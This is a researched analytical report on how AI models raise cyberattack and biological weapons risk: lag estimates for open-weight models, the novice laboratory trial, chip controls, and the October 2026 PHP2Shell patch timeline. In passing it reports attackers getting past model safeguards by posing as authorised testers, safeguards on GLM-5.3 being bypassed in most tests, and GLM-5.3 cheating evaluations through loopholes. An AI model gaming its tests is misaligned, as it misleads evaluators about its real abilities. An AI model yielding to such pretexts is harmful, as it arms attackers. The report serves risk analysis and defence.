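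AI agents can also write new hacking tools during an attack, which makes it harder to detect with software that looks for known tools. The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay Bulletin* (2026) reports research by the security company Trend Micro on a Spanish-speaking attacker who used agents in this way to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Like GTG-1002, the attacker got past the model's safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing.

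Criminals and states now use some of the same software. According to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), a financially motivated group called Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October 2026. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, several of them linked to states, and describes the effect as accelerating "their existing workflows". Attackers can instruct ARTEX in ordinary language, so it may help criminals with little training more than it helps professional spies.

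Arete's *Malicious npm packages supply chain attacks* points out that ARTEX can keep probing after most of its attempts have failed, changing tactics until one works. ARTEX is also noisy, so defenders have a chance to notice it, but Arete worries that the attackers may finish before anyone organises a response.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed

There has been no comparable series of AI-assisted biological attacks, so the evidence on organisations has to come from history. The sect Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case because it had advantages most terrorist groups lack: thousands of followers, a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, including a biologist who led much of the biological work.

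*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the sect's weapons programme partly from interviews with former members. The sect began trying to make botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison, in 1990, and later worked on anthrax. It tried to release both, without any known deaths, and its chemists had more success with sarin.

The sect's best-known biological failure came in 1993, when members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The sect had paid for staff and equipment, but scientists who later analysed samples found that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which cannot cause the usual disease. The material also contained too few spores, and the sprayer worked badly.

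People often cite this history as evidence that AI advice would not be enough. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning it is learned through practice and hard to put into words. A scientist may recognise from experience that something is wrong with a culture before any instrument confirms it, and a written answer cannot fully replace that experience.

But some of Aum's failures came from a lack of knowledge. A competent adviser could have told the group that its anthrax strain was harmless, and might have helped its scientists work out why their other efforts were failing. The sect already had people to do the laboratory work, so it could have acted on advice that a lone amateur could not have used. Although money and staff were not enough in the 1990s, we therefore cannot infer from Aum's record how a similar group would do with a good AI model.

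States have less need of language models' advice on biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme decades before these models existed. Specialised AI design tools could help states more, but there is no public evidence that any state has used them to make a weapon.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence about individuals comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, on tasks modelled on the stages of reverse genetics, a technique, also used in vaccine research, for producing a virus from its genetic material.

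Four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In a further analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

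That interval is consistent with AI either hindering or helping novices. At the low end, AI would reduce a novice's chance of success on a task by about a quarter, perhaps by confidently giving bad advice. At the high end, it would multiply that chance by more than two and a half. The estimate of 1.4 should also carry less weight because it was not the main result the trial was designed to test.

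Even a modest gain per task could matter if it applied at every stage. Imagine a project with three stages and a 50% chance of success at each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is

0.5³ = 12.5%.

If AI multiplies the chance of success at each stage by 1.4, each chance becomes 70% and the overall chance rises to about 34%. If it multiplies them by 0.74, the overall chance falls to about 5%. The trial's completion rates show no sign of the larger gain, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed it. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have found no significant difference.

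The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the rare novice who is very able or keeps trying for a year. It also did not test trained biologists, who might use the same advice better.

The trial also cannot show what later models add. A newer model might recognise a mistake from a photograph or give shorter and more reliable instructions, and people may have become better at using AI. These improvements could raise completion rates, or novices' lack of manual skill could still be the limit. As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial had repeated the comparison with models from that year.

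AI gave novices much larger gains in tests on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as those without it. The contrast suggests that people in the laboratory were often held back by something other than a lack of knowledge. It may also help explain why Anthropic found its quick tests of biological knowledge so inconclusive.

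### The hobbyist and the Ubuntu flaw

AI can make it much easier for beginners to find flaws in software. A hobbyist used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, in about two hours. Ubuntu was not an easy or neglected target, since professional developers maintain it and anyone can inspect its code.

The difference from biology is mostly how quickly a person can learn from failure. If an AI model suggests that a program has a flaw, the user can check within seconds by running the program. The model can often run the test itself, then try something else. A cell culture may take days to fail, and the failure may have several possible causes. A hobbyist with a laptop also has nearly everything a software researcher needs, while a novice biologist needs a laboratory, supplies and practice.

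The Ubuntu case is one success, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other hobbyists tried the same thing and found nothing. There was also no comparison with a similar hobbyist working without AI. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a reliable exploit, reach a valuable target and avoid arrest. But the case shows that a person outside the security industry can now sometimes do in an evening what used to require a specialist, and an individual who wants to do harm could do the same.

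### Who gains most

Criminals with modest skills have probably gained the most from AI in cyberattacks so far. The firewall campaign is the strongest evidence, because Amazon could see how limited the attackers were and how many systems they reached. States seem to have gained speed and volume, but they already had skilled staff and their own tools, so the proportional change is smaller. Even a small improvement may matter more for states, though, because of the value of what they steal. Individuals may have gained as much as criminal groups, and since the firewall attacker may have been one person, the distinction between the two is becoming less useful.

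A controlled experiment would test this ranking better than more reports of attacks. Researchers could give the same practice networks to amateurs, professional testers about as skilled as working criminals, and elite teams, then compare how far each group got with and without AI. If the elite teams improved most, skill would matter more than the firewall case suggests. Records of actual losses would help too. If AI multiplied attempted attacks while serious losses stayed level, defenders would be containing most of the extra attacks.

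In biology, small organisations with some trained staff are the most likely to gain from AI, because they could carry out a model's advice but would still have gaps in their knowledge. The measured gain for novices is small and may be zero, and states already have access to experts. The claim about small organisations is an inference from Aum's failures and the novice trial, and no published trial has tested it.

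A larger trial with 2026 models could quickly change that. If 20% of novices completed the tasks with AI and 7% without it, the case for treating individuals as a serious biological threat would be much stronger, particularly if the same people could repeat their success without supervision. A trial with trained biologists would be just as informative. If AI helped them little either, the practical obstacles that stopped Aum would probably still protect us.

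## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread

Denying access and building resilience both depend on how long attackers must wait before a frontier model's abilities become cheap or free. Estimates of that wait draw on falling costs and on tests of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are kept private.

### Falling costs

If the cost of building a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

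*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln *r*.

A capability that costs $100 million today would cost less than $1 million after about 4.2 years if costs fell 3-fold a year, 2.6 years at 6-fold and 1.1 years at 60-fold. The time to prepare would therefore range from little more than one annual budget cycle to about one American presidential term.

These three rates are assumptions, and measured rates also vary widely. *Small models, big threats* (2026), by Puri of the research organisation RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given modest score had fallen about 10-fold in a year. The paper also compares OpenAI's prices. In early 2023 the company charged $120 for GPT-4 to write a million tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. GPT-4.1, a comparable model from about two years later, cost roughly 15 times less, so the price fell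 nearly 4-fold a year.

The rates differ mainly because they measure different things. A model's size affects the cost of running it, but a smaller model may still have been expensive to train. A price includes the seller's profit. An estimate of how fast training costs are falling will be lower if it counts only better methods than if it also counts cheaper chips and copying from other models. Developers can also tune a small model to do well on familiar tests, and Puri accepts that such a model may match a larger one's score without being as useful.

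Attackers can get a capability before they can afford to build it if a better-funded developer publishes it. Suppose costs fall 6-fold a year and a developer with $20 million publishes everything it builds. That developer could afford to build a capability that costs $100 million today after about 11 months. Everyone else could download it then, about 20 months before anyone could build it for $1 million. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a better guide to when attackers will have a capability than the time until they can afford to build it.

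### The British tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind them in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software behaves without its source code. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

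AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for cyber skills.

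AISI estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months. Its earlier estimate, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was 6 to 10 months. It is plausible that the lag has narrowed, but far from certain, because the ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

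AISI's cost figures show that annual rates can easily mislead. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a fall over seven months that equates to almost 3-fold a year. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, which equates to a fall of about 15-fold a year. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. Costs could not keep falling that fast for long, and the difference probably reflects DeepSeek's low prices more than general progress.

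AISI has since built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them an easier start than intended. Zero Energy is still a good test for comparing models, because one generation always failed and the next always succeeded. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model should be able to break into Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

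### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. It judged the model's overall abilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a general lag of about six months. AISI had earlier estimated the general lag at four to eight months, using outside data.

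Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it six to seven months behind the leading closed models on a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, less than five months earlier, and gave only to selected defenders. In one test, built from flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

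The same lag in months can mean a small or a large difference in ability. If the frontier moves slowly, a model five months behind may be almost as good as the best one, but after a sudden advance it may be far worse. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match them. The lag is also measured between public releases, so it leaves out any time a developer spent using a model privately first.

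AISI says its cyber results cannot support conclusions about other fields. For biology, the general estimates of four to eight months are a rough guide to when open models will give equally good advice, though a novice would still need laboratory skills to use it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 already refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

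Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at turning them into working attacks. Hacktron, a security company, ran eight models in its own testing software and counted the real vulnerabilities each found in the same program. The open models found only slightly fewer than the closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 trial in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models at finding and confirming flaws in web applications built for the test. But the testers had planted the flaws, and none of the five closed models came from Anthropic.

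The gap is wider for exploits. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome. In an earlier test by Hacktron, only two closed models, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, completed a multi-stage attack. GLM-5.2 and an earlier Kimi model got partway, and the tester guessed they were about four months behind.

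Hacktron found a sharper difference between frontier and open models with PHP2Shell, one of several serious flaws disclosed in October 2026. The flaw involves how PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, uses a server's memory. That memory's layout varies between servers, so an exploit written for one rarely works on another. Frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, but the open models Hacktron tested never succeeded. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, but while it lasts, a criminal with an open model would find it hard to attack many different servers through this flaw.

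A test of whole attacks gave a more even result. In November 2026 Wired covered a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which models tried to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (in Romanian) reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73%. On the harder network, where the attacker had to get from one company's systems into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model, although on a real network each failure gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

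Open-weight models can now also carry out some complete attacks on widely used software. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. During this period, known as the patch gap, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable expertise.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six versions of the Firefox browser came out in September and October. For all six, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours. For the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw after Epoch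 reported it.

The low cost per attack excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including building a realistic offline test environment, and a similar amount on Chrome without success. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The two results are hard to compare because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch counted whole releases. Together, though, they show that an ability Anthropic had restricted to selected users was at least partly available to anyone later the same year.

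Some benchmark results may overstate what these models can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations. A model that gets the right answer through a loophole in the test may fail against a real target that has no such loophole, although a criminal would not mind the rule-breaking itself.

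### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, yet more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of serious new harm. He expected an open Mythos to cause more security incidents, but thought this would accelerate existing trends rather than bring a sudden change in kind. He also pointed out that warnings of disaster could now be checked against what had happened.

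A run of serious software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by the argument "but I'm nervous about it". He expects an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people who predicted instability but not catastrophe, though he still thinks some warnings were exaggerated. He notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since someone using Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the page.

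Lambert is right that a dangerous capability does not immediately cause damage, and the lack of a visible disaster in September is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could have safely released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. Between the model's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3, defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An April release would have given attackers the model before defenders did any of that work. One month is also a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims may not discover a theft until long afterwards.

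Lambert adds that open models help to balance attack and defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more, though a critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated. Open models are useful to defenders in this example, but one company's experience cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

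### Whether controls lengthen the lag

Chip controls delay a developer by making training more expensive or limiting its scale. If controls multiply the cost of a capability by *k*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the delay is ln *k* / ln *r* years. Doubling the cost would delay a developer by nearly eight months if costs fell 3-fold a year, less than five months at 6-fold and about two months at 60-fold. Even two months would add substantially to a lag of 4 to 7 months.

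It is hard to tell whether the existing controls have had such an effect. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models in these tests, so American restrictions on chip exports affect the right developers. But AISI's estimate of the lag fell while the restrictions were in force. The lag might have been even shorter without them, and nobody can observe what Z.ai or DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

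Chip controls matter much less once a model is trained, since a full run of AISI's network attack with GLM-5.2 costs only about $46. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images using models of under 30 billion weights. Most of these campaigns could run on a single chip that American export controls did not cover. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for any of them. The estimate assumes that models of this size are good enough, which Puri accepts is not fully proven. It does not cover engineered pathogens or break-ins to well-defended networks, which may need much larger models.

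A compute threshold applies rules to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats training that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a sign of possible systemic risk. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses more models with dangerous capabilities. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a developer could train a model with that capability while staying below the EU threshold in about 2.1 years. If the requirement falls 6-fold a year, this would take about 1.3 years.

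Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Puri found that ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer service calls, needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns he studied. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the legitimate work too. Compute thresholds are more useful for deciding which new frontier models to test, since those models still need a lot of computing power.

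Developers can get around limits on computing power by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, spotting and blocking customers who collect outputs in bulk might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than another restriction on chips would.

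The Decoder suggests that distillation may also help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits. A company that copies a closed model can learn only from that model's outputs, and safeguards block many requests for attack code. On this view, safeguards that stop criminals would also slow imitators. But a developer can train those skills directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 for cyber work. The company then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

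Better security for model weights at American companies is useful for preventing theft before an open equivalent exists. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had it nearly five months before GLM-5.3 became available. Better security would not have delayed GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, because their developers chose to publish them. For skills that open models soon match, preventing a theft keeps the capability from ordinary criminals for only a few months. Preventing theft matters more for skills that open models take longer to acquire, such as adapting the PHP exploit to new servers.

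## Whether defenders can use a head start

If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, a developer that shares its best model with defenders first can give them about that long to prepare. This head start, which Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, is useful only if defenders finish their work within it. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a fix is written and installed, which can take much longer than the search.

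First, someone discovers a flaw and confirms it. They report it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Everyone involved usually agrees to an embargo, meaning that nobody will publish the details before a set date. The maintainers write and test a patch, then distribute it, often through companies that include the program in their own products. Finally, whoever runs each affected computer has to install it. The computer is especially exposed during the patch gap, the time between the patch's release and its installation.

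### Which steps AI speeds up

AI has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities the most. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI said its models were finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them, and that patching was the new bottleneck. If a project's maintainers can fix 40 flaws a week and reports rise from 30 a week to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks, 600 known flaws are waiting for a patch.

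Models can also reproduce reported flaws, to rule out false alarms, and propose patches. People still have to decide whether a patch is right and whether it will break anything. The maintainers of PHP, which runs roughly 70% of websites, knew about one serious bug for two years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that they did not see it as urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

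Installing a fix also depends heavily on people. The eventual PHP fix changed what happens when a program runs out of memory, and some clean-up code no longer runs. A careful website owner would want to test the change before installing the fix.

AI makes it quicker to turn a patch into an attack. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, thinks attackers can now do this within hours or even minutes, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı* (in Turkish). If he is right, an organisation that takes a week to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that week.

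### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access found 10,000 or more vulnerabilities. But users of the software became safer only as maintainers patched those flaws and the patches reached their machines.

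OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it expanded in June. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for authorised security work. SecurityWeek reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary model. Defenders without special access could therefore use a model that did nearly as well on this test. However, the test doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws, and an ordinary model may refuse legitimate security work.

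Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, which sends security engineers to work with the maintainers of widely used open-source programs. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers check findings before the maintainers see them, then help write and test patches and coordinate disclosure. This deals with the backlog more directly than another model would, because it gives maintainers extra people as well as extra reports.

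Between March and June, human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's Codex Security tool as fixed, while automatic checks counted over 500,000, according to OpenAI figures reported by TestingCatalog (2026). The smaller figure is safer to rely on, since flagged code may disappear for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

Some defenders dislike depending on the companies that control these models. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on cybersecurity at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, compares the companies to a for-profit fire service. She worries that they could sell the means of attack to some customers and the defence to others, while unpaid volunteers do much of the patching. Smaller organisations may also be unable to pay. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, focused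 on organisations with few security resources. This would help a small hospital find its weaknesses, but the hospital would still need someone to fix them.

### What GPT-6 Cyber found

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced work such as penetration testing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and planned to give it to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

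OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes by the time OpenAI announced the model.

The Linux results are larger, but the flaws are further from being fixed. In mid-October, before releasing the model, OpenAI ran it on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackaday reports that the run found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and built 948 working exploits, for about $1.2 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. The exploits only work for someone who already has limited access to a computer. They give that person full control, which is often the second stage of an attack.

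Of the 948 exploits, 588 used previously unknown flaws. The other 360 used known flaws but still worked on a standard desktop version of Linux. This is good evidence that finding flaws was not the main obstacle to making Linux safer.

OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers and proposed patches for them, but The Indian Express does not report how many in total the maintainers had patched. During the ten days of the run, other contributors patched more than 100 similar kernel flaws. At that rate of about ten a day, patching the 588 new flaws alone would take about two months if nobody found any more.

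A separate kernel flaw shows how long a fix can take to reach users. An Anthropic employee reported the flaw, and the company's Claude model wrote a working attack that could take over some servers remotely. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. By then a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and had seen what looked like attackers searching for them. Hackaday had not seen mass exploitation.

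### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best test of a head start so far is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that can let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Moses reports that Amazon recorded the first known attack attempt on 17 October. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) dates the advisory and fixes to 21 October. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed the flaws as exploited on 26 October, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

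The earlier history comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) and from Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (in Spanish), which draws on the PHP Foundation's chronology. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* gives the times of the later attempts.

| Date (2026, UTC) | What happened | Source |
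|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif, a security firm in Patch the Planet, begins auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools | Tom's Hardware |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to exploit a problem the maintainers had noticed in 2024; OpenAI independently finds the same cause | Xataka |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security firm in Google Cloud, reports its own findings | Xataka |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server | Moses |
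| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers leak, and PHP brings the release forward by a day | Xataka |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attack attempts reach Amazon's decoys | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes the fix before the embargo ends | Xataka |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The embargo ends and PHP releases the patches | Infosecurity Magazine |
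| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities | ITPro |

Calif took 12 days to find an exploitable flaw in PHP, with AI doing part of the work and people choosing where to look. The repair took another 71 days because it required major changes to PHP's core. The first known attempt to exploit the flaw came on day 67 of the repair. If the maintainers had finished in 60 days, the patch would have been available a week before that attempt.

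Nobody has explained the attempt of 17 October. The known leaks started three days later, so they cannot have caused it. Someone within the embargo may have passed on the details earlier, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, as OpenAI and Wiz did. Independent discovery would be more worrying, because secrecy among defenders could not have prevented it. In either case, a long embargo becomes riskier as more people and models search the same code.

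The head start was most useful to organisations that could protect many others. PHP gave the patches to Linux distributors in advance. In the hours before the announcement, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, developed ways to block the attacks, according to Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026). OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the company patched 5,000 servers hosting more than six million websites without its customers having to do anything. Some of those sites ran on eight old PHP versions, for which OVHcloud had to write its own fixes.

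People outside the embargo had almost no warning. The Metropolitan Police in London, several Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* adds that Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance. These shutdowns disrupted services even where no attacker got in.

The consultant whose forum post was among the first leaks had been trying to warn others and says he did not know about the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended his company's early release, noting that it had made the fix public rather than keeping it for its own customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. An embargo protects people who don't know about a flaw only if they can act quickly once it ends, so some of them understandably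 would rather know sooner. But the leaks gave attackers the same notice while most defenders still had no patch to install.

### Attempts and confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

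The attackers' best-documented successes were against 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP. Hacktron reports that the attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux kernel flaw to take full control of the firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which uncovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

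Two security companies withdrew earlier reports of successful attacks. Sophos had announced a break-in at one of its customers, but said on 22 October that it had found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had blamed the PHP flaws for a breach at a European government agency, but later said it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The commands that looked like the work of an AI agent came only after the intruders were inside the network.

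The small number of break-ins found so far is probably due to more than quick patching, though investigators may still find older ones. Attackers also have to adapt the exploit to each server. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike considers a universal exploit unlikely but thinks attackers could build reliable ones for common configurations. Another company, VulnCheck, has already built one that works on several versions of PHP. Defenders were partly lucky that this flaw was so hard to exploit. With a simpler flaw, the same leak could have let attackers compromise thousands of servers before the patch came out.

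### Patches that did not reach the machine

One week after the PHP patch came out, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet had fallen by about 67%, but nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had at least one, according to Wiz figures reported by Hacktron. An organisation stays exposed until it fixes its last vulnerable machine. If each machine independently had a 67% chance of being patched, an organisation with three would have only about a 30% chance of patching them all.

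Many owners did not know they were running PHP. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and was still investigating 354. Other owners ran versions that PHP no longer supports. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* puts the share at more than a third of PHP websites, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 73% of installations. PHP's security team published minimal fixes for three unsupported versions, but these take more skill to install than an ordinary update.

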